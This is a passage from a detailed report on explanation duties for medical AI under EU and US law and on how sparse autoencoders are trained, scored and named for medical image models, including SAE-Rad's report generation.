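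Penalties for breaking these duties are also lower than the widely quoted 7% of turnover. Article 99 sets each ceiling as a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling of €35 million or 7% applies only to prohibited practices, such as social scoring. The ceiling is €15 million or 3% for breaches of providers' and deployers' duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect information. A device manufacturer with a turnover of €2 billion would therefore face at most €60 million for an inadequate technical file, compared with €140 million under the 7% ceiling. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies, and the 2026 amendment extended this to somewhat larger firms for the two lesser ceilings. Article 99 does not list Article 86 among the duties with a fixed ceiling, so national law sets the penalty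 for breaching it.

The duties may shrink before they take effect. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed reforms to device law. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) describes the proposal as a response to long-standing complaints from industry. One part would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act, including Articles 11, 13 and 14, does not apply directly to products in Section B. The Commission would instead write AI requirements into rules under device law.

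In the Digital Omnibus, Parliament and the Council moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. Devices instead get what Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) calls a more limited mechanism. A new paragraph in Article 2 lets the Commission limit particular duties, including those in Articles 11, 13 and 14, where the product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties apply to devices.

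The MDR has no requirement covering the interpretation of outputs. The amending Regulation's preamble lists "a lack of transparency of the AI system" among the risks that the AI Act addresses in addition to product law. The MDR and the AI Act overlap much more on technical documentation and risk management, so those requirements are more likely to be trimmed.

The full Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text for the December 2025 proposal. According to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, from the Romanian news site Calea Europeană, Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. The committee supports removing duplicate requirements in the AI Act and the MDR, and wants the Commission to propose tailored rules for AI devices. It also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for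 high-risk devices.

The proposal would also lower the risk class of certain software, according to Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR*. This change could matter just as much, because a device is high-risk under the AI Act only if an outside body has to assess it. The heavier duties would therefore usually not apply to software that dropped to class I, whichever section of Annex I device law ended up in.

### The American exemption for reviewable advice

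In the United States, software that shows clinicians the basis for its advice can sometimes avoid regulation as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must display or analyse medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. It must not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as those from a laboratory test or a heart monitor.

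The condition about images excludes radiology and pathology models from the exemption, however good their explanations are. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would still regulate the mammography model as a device if its manufacturer added a flawless list of features. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but it cannot waive the exclusion, which is in the statute.

The exemption could apply to a language model that reads a patient's written record, such as the one that might overlook an allergy and recommend an unsafe drug. Under the FDA's guidance, a reviewable basis includes a plain-language account of the method, its data and its validation results, and the patient information that the software used or lacked. A physician could check the recommendation against a treatment guideline and the patient's allergy list. An active feature called "penicillin allergy"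 would give her much less to check, because she cannot independently tell what the feature means or whether the recommendation depended on it.

Image-analysis devices go through FDA review instead. For software that helps radiologists detect and diagnose disease, federal rules require the manufacturer to give the agency a detailed description of the algorithm and its limitations, and test results showing whether readers perform better with the device. The labelling must warn users of situations in which the device may fail. The manufacturer does not have to explain the device's output for each scan. Articles 11 to 14 of the AI Act contain no directly equivalent requirement to test readers, and none of the seven SAE studies measured reader performance.

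The FDA published more general draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 and had not finalised it by early 2026. The draft recommends that manufacturers tell users about a model's inputs, outputs, performance and limits, and it includes a sample summary sheet. Even final FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

The transparency principles that the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued together in June 2024 define transparency as communicating appropriate information about a device, including its logic "when available", to the relevant audiences. These audiences include clinicians, patients, hospital administrators and payers. Because of the words "when available", a manufacturer can follow the principles with a model whose reasoning nobody can describe.

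### What a refused borrower gets

US law gives a person who is refused a loan more explanation than it gives a patient with a mammogram. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

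The official commentary on Regulation B goes further. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. It must disclose the real reason even when the applicant would struggle to see how it relates to credit, as in the commentary's example of a car's age. The commentary also allows the lender to choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, then reporting the factors with the largest shortfalls.

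This standard would rule out the software's explanation in the invented mammogram example. The scanner's texture raised the score far more than the mass did, so the notice would have to name the scanner. That reason would baffle the radiologist, but it would reveal the fault. Credit law thus requires a faithful rationale even when it is less satisfying to read. The standard is easier to meet in credit, where a traditional scorecard has perhaps a dozen named factors. An image model starts from millions of pixels, and someone has to name its features before anyone can report them.

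The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, said in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that explanations produced after the fact are approximations, and that the lender must be able to validate their accuracy. The bureau has since changed direction, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents. The duty to give applicants specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on any circular.

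The contrast also holds in Europe. Annex III of the AI Act includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so a refused borrower will be able to invoke Article 86, while most patients will not. One argument for the difference is that a borrower usually gets no explanation from anyone else, whereas a patient can ask her doctor, but this assumes the doctor knows why the model gave its score.

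The table lists each duty with its recipient and its status in December 2026.

| Duty | Who informs whom | Reason required for each case? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider to notified bodies and authorities | No | Devices from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | No, but the deployer must be able to interpret the output | Devices from 2 August 2028 |
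| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider to the people overseeing the system | Not expressly | Devices from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the affected person | Yes, for Annex III systems only | Formally since 2 August 2026; practical effect doubtful before 2 December 2027 |
| Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer to notified body and users | No | In force |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Organisation taking the decision to the person affected | Yes, if the decision is solely automated | In force |
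| US decision-support exemption | Developer to clinician | Yes, as a condition of exemption; image analysis excluded | In force |
| FDA rules for diagnostic imaging software | Manufacturer to the FDA, and to users through labelling | No | In force |
| FDA, Health Canada and MHRA principles | Manufacturer to clinicians, patients and others | No | Not binding |
| US Regulation B (credit) | Lender to refused applicant | Yes, the specific principal reasons | In force |

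## Training a dictionary on a medical image model, and what the fit scores show

To show an image model's features to a notified body or a radiologist, a manufacturer would first have to train an SAE on that model. Training needs no labels and doesn't change the model. But several choices affect which features the SAE finds, and the usual scores for judging an SAE are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

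### From a scan to a dictionary

The developer first picks a model and a layer. Medical studies often use the final embedding, because task-specific classifiers take it as input. Wesp and colleagues use the final embeddings of BiomedParse and DINOv3, and Renzulli and colleagues use that of MedCLIP, which has 512 numbers. An SAE trained on the final embedding can show what the embedding contains, but not how the model computed it. A finding that an early layer detected and a later layer discarded will not appear.

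An SAE also relies on concepts combining by addition in the embedding. Renzulli and colleagues tested this assumption by placing two chest X-rays in opposite corners of a blank canvas and comparing the combined image's embedding with a weighted sum of the X-rays' separate embeddings. Over 100,000 pairs, the average cosine similarity was 0.97, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. This supports the assumption, though two separate X-rays on a canvas are a simpler case than two diseases in one lung.

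Then the developer decides how much of the image each activation should cover. Wesp and colleagues use one embedding per two-dimensional slice of a scan, so a feature can show that a slice contains liver but not where. Tissue slides are too large for a model to process whole, so pathology models work on small patches. Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, use patches 120 micrometres across, and each feature's activations across the patches form a map of the tissue. Even a patch that small holds many cells, and Vilars and colleagues suspect that immune cells are often too small and scattered to affect its embedding much.

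Both teams also had to choose the size of the dictionary and the number of features active at once. Renzulli and colleagues chose 8,192 features, of which 16 (about 0.2%) are active on a typical image. Another 30% are dead. Wesp and colleagues tried 32 configurations for each model, combining four dictionary sizes (from 1,024 to 8,192 features) with eight sparsity patterns. They chose 8,192 features for both models, with an average of 160 active per slice for BiomedParse and 40 for DINOv3.

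Wesp and colleagues used 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans at ten institutions, and held back three institutions for testing. That is nearly 500 slices per scan, and neighbouring slices look almost alike, so the data contain far fewer independent examples than slices. They also trained SAEs on an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights. Any score that this copy can match is weak evidence of what the real model has learned.

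### Good reconstruction of a useless embedding

The standard measure of reconstruction is R², the share of the variation in the embeddings that the SAE reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average embedding. R² is 0 for an SAE that always returns the average and 1 for an SAE that reconstructs every embedding perfectly. The table compares R² with two other scores, explained below.

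| Score | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Untrained BiomedParse |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², all configurations | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
| AUC of a classifier using SAE features | about 0.82 (optimal configuration) | about 0.85 (optimal configuration) | 0.606–0.651 |
| Monosemanticity, all configurations | 0.036–0.394 | 0.356–0.714 | 0.038–0.202 |

The best SAE for the untrained network scores better on reconstruction than every SAE for DINOv3, but its features are of little use for recognising anatomy. This can happen because an untrained network still turns similar images into similar numbers, and an SAE can learn to compress those numbers whether or not they mean anything.

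A dictionary with a low R² misses part of the embedding, but one with a high R² may still miss something important, because R² is an average. If a finding appears on one slice in a thousand, an SAE that doesn't capture it at all will have only a slightly lower R².

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show how large this gap can be, using artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them, with some directions appearing often and most appearing rarely. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features. The other three types, including the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs that Wesp and colleagues combine, recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The medical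 dictionaries may well do better, because the artificial test was harder, with 32 features per dimension against five to eight, but nobody has a list of BiomedParse's true features to check them against.

### How much task performance survives

A more demanding test compares a classifier trained on the SAE's features with one trained on the full embedding. Wesp and colleagues do this for tasks such as recognising which organs are in view, and report the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. Classifiers trained on the full embeddings reach an AUC of 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3. Those trained on only ten SAE features reach 87.8% and 82.4% of those AUCs, respectively.

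These percentages overstate how well the method works, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, which is already 55% of 0.907. Ten features keep about 73% of BiomedParse's advantage over guessing and 61% of DINOv3's. The best SAE on the untrained network reaches 37% by the same measure.

The result is still useful because a person can inspect ten features but not 1,536 numbers. However, the tasks are easy. The scans exclude disease, and a liver fills much of a slice, while an early tumour may fill a few pixels.

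The image retrieval scores call for similar caution. Wesp and colleagues searched for similar slices using only the five most active features, and the BiomedParse results were 97.7% as close to the original slice as those from a search on the full embedding. But a search using only one feature reached 95%. This may mean that one feature contains nearly all the information needed for retrieval, or that most BiomedParse embeddings are similar to one another. The paper doesn't report a score for randomly chosen slices, which would show which explanation is right.

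An SAE is usually unnecessary if the aim is only to detect something. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks for language models. It used validation data to choose the best method for each task, first from five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations, and then from those five plus classifiers built on SAE features. With plenty of training data, an SAE classifier was chosen on 14 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than with the five ordinary methods alone. Adding SAE classifiers also didn't help when data were scarce or one answer was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did worse on mislabelled data and on test data unlike the training data.

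Kantamneni and colleagues had expected readable features to be an advantage in difficult conditions like these. They also used the features to find spurious cues and labelling errors, but simpler baselines gave similar results.

### What a monosemanticity score counts

Reconstruction and task performance both leave open whether a single feature stands for a single thing. To measure that, Wesp and colleagues take the ten slices that activate a feature most and multiply two numbers:

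$$M(f) = C(f)\,S(f), \qquad S(f) = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log 121}$$

*C* is coherence, the number of organs visible in both slices of a pair divided by the number visible in either, averaged over all pairs. *S* is specificity. *H(p)* is the entropy of the organ counts over the ten slices, which grows as the counts spread over more organs. There are 121 organ labels.

If all ten slices show the liver and nothing else, *C* and *S* are both 1, and so is *M*. If all ten show the same eight abdominal organs, *C* is still 1, but *H(p)* is log 8, so *S* and *M* fall to 0.57. The second feature is just as consistent as the first, but it scores lower because abdominal slices contain many organs.

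Other properties of the score matter more for clinical use. It only covers organs, so it would not recognise a feature for a type of scanner as such, but that feature could still score highly if the scanner was used mainly for knees. Ten neighbouring slices from one patient would also look very coherent. The score for a whole configuration is the average score of its ten best features, out of as many as 8,192.

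DINOv3, which was trained on general images, scores clearly higher than BiomedParse, which was trained on biomedical ones. Wesp and colleagues suggest that a rich representation matters more than training on biomedical images. That may be so, but the only untrained control uses BiomedParse's architecture, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from training and how much from model design. The DINOv3 configuration with the highest monosemanticity ranked 11th of 32 on task performance, so its cleaner features came with weaker performance.

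BiomedParse's monosemanticity scores overlap with those of its untrained copy. Its best SAE configurations score well above any trained on the random-weight copy, but its worst score no better than the worst random ones. Monosemanticity therefore distinguishes trained from untrained models only if the developer has chosen the SAE's settings well.

Renzulli and colleagues measure something similar on chest X-rays, the entropy of each feature's correlations with a set of diagnostic labels. The average is 2.25 bits for SAE features and 2.38 for the raw embedding. This is equivalent to a typical SAE feature spreading its correlations evenly over 4.8 findings, compared with 5.2 for a raw neuron. They picked the SAE configuration with the lowest entropy, which makes the small improvement less impressive. Part of the spread is unavoidable, since findings such as fluid in the lungs and an enlarged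 heart often occur together.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers usually test a machine-written description of a feature by using it to predict where else the feature activates. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions scored about equally well for both, so the test can fail to distinguish a trained language model from an untrained one.

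The features themselves differed. Those from random networks tended to respond to a single word or word fragment and didn't become more abstract in later layers. An SAE can find "the word *liver*" in a random network because the word is already distinct in the input. For images, the equivalent might be a feature for bright slices or a black border, which a language model could describe accurately even if the network had learned nothing.

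Wesp and colleagues left the untrained network out of their naming test, arguing that it lacks semantic structure. Its low AUC makes the omission reasonable, but Heap and colleagues' result makes a random control more necessary in the naming test than in the others.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. In one version, they fixed every feature's direction at random and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, directions could move only a little from their random starting points. On a real language model, these restricted SAEs scored close to normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for classification with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model. A medical study therefore needs two controls, one with an untrained network and one that applies a barely trained dictionary to the trained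 network. Wesp and colleagues do not report the second.

### Checks against cells and genes

Organ labels and machine-written descriptions are both indirect evidence. In pathology, researchers can compare features with something measured in the tissue. An early example from the company PathAI, *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024), found features whose strength correlated with the number of cells of a given type in a patch. A feature for plasma cells, a kind of immune cell, appeared in two SAEs trained on different data. The group's 2025 follow-up, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, reported that such features were missing from a model trained on natural images.

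However, the cell counts came from PathAI's own software rather than people. A correlation between a feature and a count therefore measured agreement between two models, which could share the same mistakes.

Vilars and colleagues avoid this problem by using gene activity. A laboratory technique records where each gene transcript lies on the same piece of tissue as in the image. Three marker genes identify plasma cells, for example. The benchmark, BioScore, covers 52 such cell identities on 27 tissue sections from 13 organs. Neither the image model nor the SAE is trained on gene data.

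To compute the score, Vilars and colleagues cluster each model's SAE features into 3,000 groups, so that a larger dictionary doesn't give a model more chances to match. For each cell identity, they find the group whose activity across the tissue correlates best with the marker genes, and they subtract a penalty if the group also correlates with other identities. The eight pathology models scored between 0.299 and 0.371, and the three natural-image models between 0.214 and 0.232. The best groups for pancreatic islet cells reached correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, but no model had a useful group for mast cells.

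One of the natural-image models was a version of DINOv3, so its advantage in the study of CT and MRI scans does not extend to tissue. A plausible reason is that organs have outlines that any good vision model can detect, while distinguishing cell types requires training on stained tissue. However, the two studies differ in almost every respect, including the biomedical models they tested.

BioScore is the best evidence so far that features in a medical SAE correspond to something outside the model, but it is modest evidence about any single feature. The chosen group's correlation with its cell identity averaged 0.21 to 0.37, depending on the model. A supervised regression model, trained to predict the marker-gene activity from the full embedding, reached 0.33 to 0.54. The comparison favored the SAE groups, because Vilars and colleagues picked each group on the same sections they scored but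 tested the regression model on sections it had not seen. Both methods ranked the models in nearly the same order, so SAE groups seem good enough for comparing models, but a pathologist who relied on one group to locate B cells would often be wrong.

### Another seed, another dictionary

Before training, an SAE's weights are set to random numbers generated from a seed. If there were one correct list of features, the seed should hardly affect which features the SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched the features of the two dictionaries as closely as possible and counted a match as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features in a small language model and only 30% in Llama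 3 8B, where each dictionary had 131,000 features.

Many of the unmatched features had accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other dictionary contained nothing like it. A feature can therefore be described accurately and still be missing from the next training run. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. TopK SAEs were less stable than older SAEs with a sparsity penalty.

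Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by changing the dictionary's size. A canonical set of features would be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. When they moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and it broke the features down, splitting "Einstein", for instance, into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries thus add both new concepts and new combinations of old ones. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

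Research from 2026 is less discouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing them also did much less harm to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable features, even when four times as many were removed.

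They also found that the unstable features, taken together, covered much the same region of activation space in every run, though each SAE divided that region differently. They built more stable dictionaries by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that recurred. These dictionaries reconstructed the activations nearly as well as usual.

Feature stability seems to depend heavily on sparsity. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. It also shows that statistics from a single run predict fairly well which features will recur (AUC 0.869), so a developer may not need to train dozens of SAEs to find the unstable ones.

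All of these seed experiments used language models. Vilars and colleagues trained five SAEs per image model and got nearly the same BioScore each time, but an average over 52 cell identities can stay the same while the groups behind it change. Wesp and colleagues report no comparison between seeds. Their dictionaries are small, which should help seeds agree, but the one for BiomedParse averages 160 active features per slice, which would be a concern in a language model.

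### An explanation that must outlast an update

None of this matters much while the manufacturer keeps both the image model and the SAE frozen, because the same scan then always gives the same features. But when hospitals buy new scanners or the supplier of the foundation model releases a new version, the old SAE no longer fits the activations. The manufacturer then has to train another one, and reusing the old seed won't bring back the old features, because the activations have changed.

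A pathologist's software might list "cribriform glands" as the main feature behind a grade, then, after an update, give the same slide the same grade but list "fused glands" and "pale cytoplasm". Both lists may be fair descriptions of the embedding, but she can't tell whether the model now grades differently or only the dictionary has changed. Her earlier report also cites a feature that is no longer in the dictionary. The hospital's instructions for interpreting the output and the manufacturer's technical file would be out of date for the same reason. Zafeiriou and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's result in their study of Gleason grading. The stability of Zafeiriou and colleagues' own maps is discussed below, along with their tests of what the model relies on.

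A manufacturer could reduce the problem by training several SAEs before release, naming only the features that recur, and checking which ones remain after each update. This would favour common findings, because the unstable features in GPT-2 were the ones that fired rarely, and a feature for a rare cancer would also fire rarely. Removing such a feature might barely change a model's average performance but still change the result for the few patients with the disease.

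Instability is less of an obstacle for a developer checking the model. If a scanner's effect is spread over different features in each run but always lies in the same region of activation space, the developer can remove the whole region and see whether the scores change. That test does not depend on how any one dictionary divides the region, whereas a list of named features for a clinician does.

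## Giving features clinical names and turning them into reports

A trained SAE's features are numbered directions without names. Before a radiologist can use feature 162, someone has to work out what it responds to and name it. Researchers usually use a language model for this. Abdulaal and colleagues went furthest with SAE-Rad (2024), which names its features automatically and then uses a language model to turn the names of the active ones into a radiology report.

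### A name from ten reports

SAE-Rad starts with Rad-DINO, an image model for chest X-rays that summarises each one in a "class token", an embedding of 768 numbers. Abdulaal and colleagues trained a gated SAE with 49,152 features on the class tokens of about 240,000 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection that pairs each X-ray with a radiologist's report. About 14 features are active on a typical image, and these active features account for 84% of the variation in the embeddings. At this stage, all the information about an image comes from Rad-DINO.

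To name each feature, the software finds the ten X-rays that activate it most and passes the radiologists' reports on them, but not the X-rays themselves, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model. Claude writes a one-sentence description of what the reports have in common. Rad-DINO affects the name only by determining which ten reports Claude receives.

This connection can be loose. In one of the paper's examples, Claude counted an enlarged heart in seven of the ten reports and an abnormal aorta in five. It named the feature an enlarged heart "in conjunction with thoracic aortic abnormalities", although at most five of the reports mention both. The instructions encourage this by asking for the most precise description possible, allowing "and", and discouraging "or". A feature that tracked old age might produce the same ten reports, because older patients often have both conditions.

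A name based on reports also can't include anything that radiologists leave out of them. Abdulaal and colleagues show features for body piercings and for inverted X-rays, in which black and white are swapped. A report may well mention neither. The scanner texture in the invented mammography case would pose the same problem, so Claude would have to name that feature after whatever else the ten reports shared.

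The opposite problem arises when a phrase appears almost everywhere. Radiologists routinely write that there is no pneumothorax, meaning no air has leaked into the space around the lung. In the paper's sample prompt, the feature with the highest importance score is named "the absence of pneumothorax". Rad-DINO may represent this absence, but Claude may also have picked out a stock phrase.

The level of detail in radiologists' reports may limit the useful size of the dictionary. In a test on 60 X-rays, doubling the number of features raised the explained variance from 84% to 91%, but the generated reports scored slightly worse. Abdulaal and colleagues suggest that radiologists' reports may not contain enough detail to describe very fine features.

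### From names to findings

For a new X-ray, SAE-Rad selects every feature whose strength exceeds a threshold τ:

$$I(x) = \{\, i : f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert > \tau \,\}$$

The directions in this SAE can have any length, so the software multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction. It rescales the results to importance scores between 0 and 1 and gives them to Claude with the feature names. Claude also gets the reason for the examination and up to three of the patient's earlier reports. Claude then writes five or six sentences of findings, again without seeing the X-ray.

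The prompt includes a warning that some features may be inaccurate or only loosely related to the image. It also includes instructions for Claude to resolve conflicts by importance score or majority, and to add implications and deductions. Claude can therefore drop, soften or add to a feature.

One published report describes clear lungs, then adds that small nodules and faint opacities may be present but "are not well appreciated on this chest radiograph". The radiologist's own report mentions neither. Claude had no way to judge what was visible, so it was probably trying to reconcile conflicting feature names. Another report on a patient with clear lungs refers to a history of melanoma, which the X-ray could not have shown.

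### How much is verifiably faithful

Abdulaal and colleagues describe SAE-Rad as "verifiably faithful to the underlying model". That model, Rad-DINO, outputs an embedding rather than a diagnosis, so the claim can only mean that the report conveys what the embedding contains.

This claim is reasonable for the SAE itself, and a developer can check it by measuring the reconstruction error. The feature names need separate tests, but the paper reports no scores for individual names. The final text is the hardest part to verify, because Claude's reasons for keeping one feature and dropping another are as hidden as those of the vision-language models that SAE-Rad is meant to improve on.

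In the version they tested, Abdulaal and colleagues prompted Claude not to use the word "feature" or simply list the features, so readers can't trace a sentence back to a feature. They note that software could instead join the feature names into a report without a language model, at negligible cost. Each statement would then belong to one feature, and a radiologist could call up the ten X-rays behind it. The researchers give no quality scores for such reports, which would probably read badly.

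The researchers checked two feature names against images without using reports. They trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to draw a chest X-ray from a Rad-DINO class token. Then they changed the strength of one feature, rebuilt the embedding and generated an image from it. Raising the pacemaker feature added a pacemaker to the image, and setting it to zero removed the device. A feature for an enlarged heart behaved similarly. This is good evidence for those two names, but the researchers picked the features by hand and report no scores for the edited images. The generator also learned from X-rays in which certain findings usually occur together, so it might draw another finding that the feature does not represent.

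### How good the reports are

RadFact, the main measure of report quality, uses a language model to check what share of the generated sentences follow from the radiologist's report (precision, P) and what share of the radiologist's sentences follow from the generated report (recall, R). The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), combines the two. The table also shows agreement with the radiologist's report on 14 common labels, averaged over the labels, and BLEU-4, which measures overlap in runs of up to four words.

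| System | RadFact F1 | F1 on 14 labels | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied report of the most similar X-ray | 30.0 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 | 1.9 |
| MAIRA-1 | 47.8 | 38.6 | 14.2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 | 23.1 |

On RadFact, SAE-Rad scores about the same as CheXagent, a chest X-ray model trained on 1.1 million scans, and well below Microsoft's MAIRA-2. In a separate test on 60 X-rays, adding the reason for the examination and the patient's earlier reports raised SAE-Rad's F1 from 32.7 to 38.5. Recall rose from 28.2 to 39.8, while precision fell slightly. The paper does not describe giving CheXagent the same text, so SAE-Rad's 0.3-point lead over it is little evidence that SAE-Rad is the better model.

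The result on the 14 labels is stronger. SAE-Rad scores almost nine points higher than a system that uses Rad-DINO's embeddings to find the most similar X-ray and copies its report. The names and the patient's records together therefore carry clinical information that copying misses. RadFact may also underrate SAE-Rad, because it counts a correct finding as an error if the radiologist left it out. In one case, SAE-Rad reported a dialysis catheter that was visible on the X-ray but missing from the radiologist's report.

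The reader study covered only ten X-rays, with three reports on each. One radiologist, in the third year of specialty training, reviewed the reports without knowing which system had written them. The radiologist edited or deleted 132 of the 165 sentences, including 45 of SAE-Rad's 59, 52 of CheXagent's 62 and 35 of the 44 in the copied reports. SAE-Rad's "almost half" rate of clinically significant errors is based on three errors, compared with eight for CheXagent and five for the copied reports. The radiologist corrected text and made no clinical decisions.

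As of late 2026, all of these systems and the version of Claude behind SAE-Rad are more than two years old, so the scores don't show what the same design could achieve now. A developer could swap in a newer language model without retraining the SAE and might get better names and prose. But no language model could recover a finding in the image that the active features missed.

MAIRA-2 has since become publicly available, and in 2025 Bouzid and colleagues still counted it among the most capable public models for chest X-ray reports. Stephanie Hyland and Daniel Castro, who worked on SAE-Rad, also worked on that study. In it, MAIRA-2 writes the reports, and the researchers use an SAE to examine the model's internal workings.

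### Who names a feature, and who checks the name

Other researchers test the names directly. The most recent study in the table is *Explanations that Transfer* by Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), who work on medical text search at the French health-technology company Doctolib.

| Study | What the naming model saw | Test of the name | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulaal and colleagues | Reports on the 10 most activating X-rays | Edited images for two features | No score for names |
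| Wesp and colleagues | 5 varied images from the top 20, with scan details | Pick the true name from five, given the same images | First for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features |
| Renzulli and colleagues | 15 top images and 15 of middling strength | Separate 30 activating images from 30 others | 21 names above 70% accuracy |
| Bouzid and colleagues | 50 text samples, half of them activating | Separate activating from non-activating text in about 200 new samples | 288 of 16,384 features above F1 0.75 |
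| Bouchacourt and Brison | 5 passages and 5 queries that activate the feature, and 2 passages that don't | Predict activation on new texts | Correlation of 0.44, lower on other collections |

All four studies that reported scores used a language model both to name features and to judge the results. In pathology, Zafeiriou and colleagues avoided this by matching features with areas that several pathologists had annotated.

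Wesp and colleagues named the features with MedGemma, a medical model from Google that can read images. A second instance of MedGemma saw the same images and ranked five names, one belonging to the feature and four belonging to other features. Guessing would put the right name first for 20 features in 100, so 83 and 70 are high scores. Wesp and colleagues argue that MedGemma wasn't just recognising its own wording, because the two instances ran independently with different prompts.

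The test is still easy for two reasons. The other four names came from randomly chosen features, so the judge might only have to tell a liver scan from a knee scan. The judge also saw the same images used to name the feature, so the test can't show whether the name fits other images that activate it. The test covered only the 100 features per model with the highest monosemanticity scores.

Wesp and colleagues also tried using the names to search for images. They asked for an axial CT of the abdomen in an elderly patient, and a language model chose the features whose names matched. The search found abdominal CT images with DINOv3 but returned chest images with BiomedParse. Both searches had trouble with the patient's age. This is a more practical test of the names, but they ran only one query.

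Renzulli and colleagues used a harder test in one respect, because they drew the 30 activating images from all those that activated the feature, even weakly. Their best name reached 82% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they shuffled the names among the features as a control, accuracy fell.

The paper compares the SAE's 21 names above 70% with only two for MedCLIP's raw neurons. However, MedCLIP has only 512 neurons, while the SAE has 8,192 features, about 5,700 of them live. If the test covered all the neurons and live features, the success rate was about 0.4% for both. The SAE may still have an advantage, because the 21 names exclude duplicates and the full distribution of scores favours the SAE, but that advantage is much smaller than 21 to two.

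Four of the 21 names describe fluid around the right lung plus some further detail, such as "possible loculations" (separate pockets of fluid). When the comparison images are random, a judge can get most answers right by looking only for the fluid. The score is therefore evidence for the general part of the name, but only weak evidence for the added details.

Unusually, Bouzid and colleagues scored nearly every feature in the dictionary. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write and test the names using only text, because earlier studies had questioned its ability to read chest X-rays. Only 1.8% of the features had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. Even 0.75 is not far above the 0.67 that a judge would get on a balanced set by always answering yes, since it would find every activating sample and be right half the time.

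Some of the best names were specific, such as one for the placement or removal of chest tubes (0.96) and another for the use of the word "however" (0.93). MAIRA-2 takes both text and images as input, so the chest-tube feature might respond to a tube in the X-ray, to the words "chest tube" in an earlier report, or to both. GPT-4o received only a placeholder in place of the image, so the name it gave the feature can't show which.

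### A name that fits every top image

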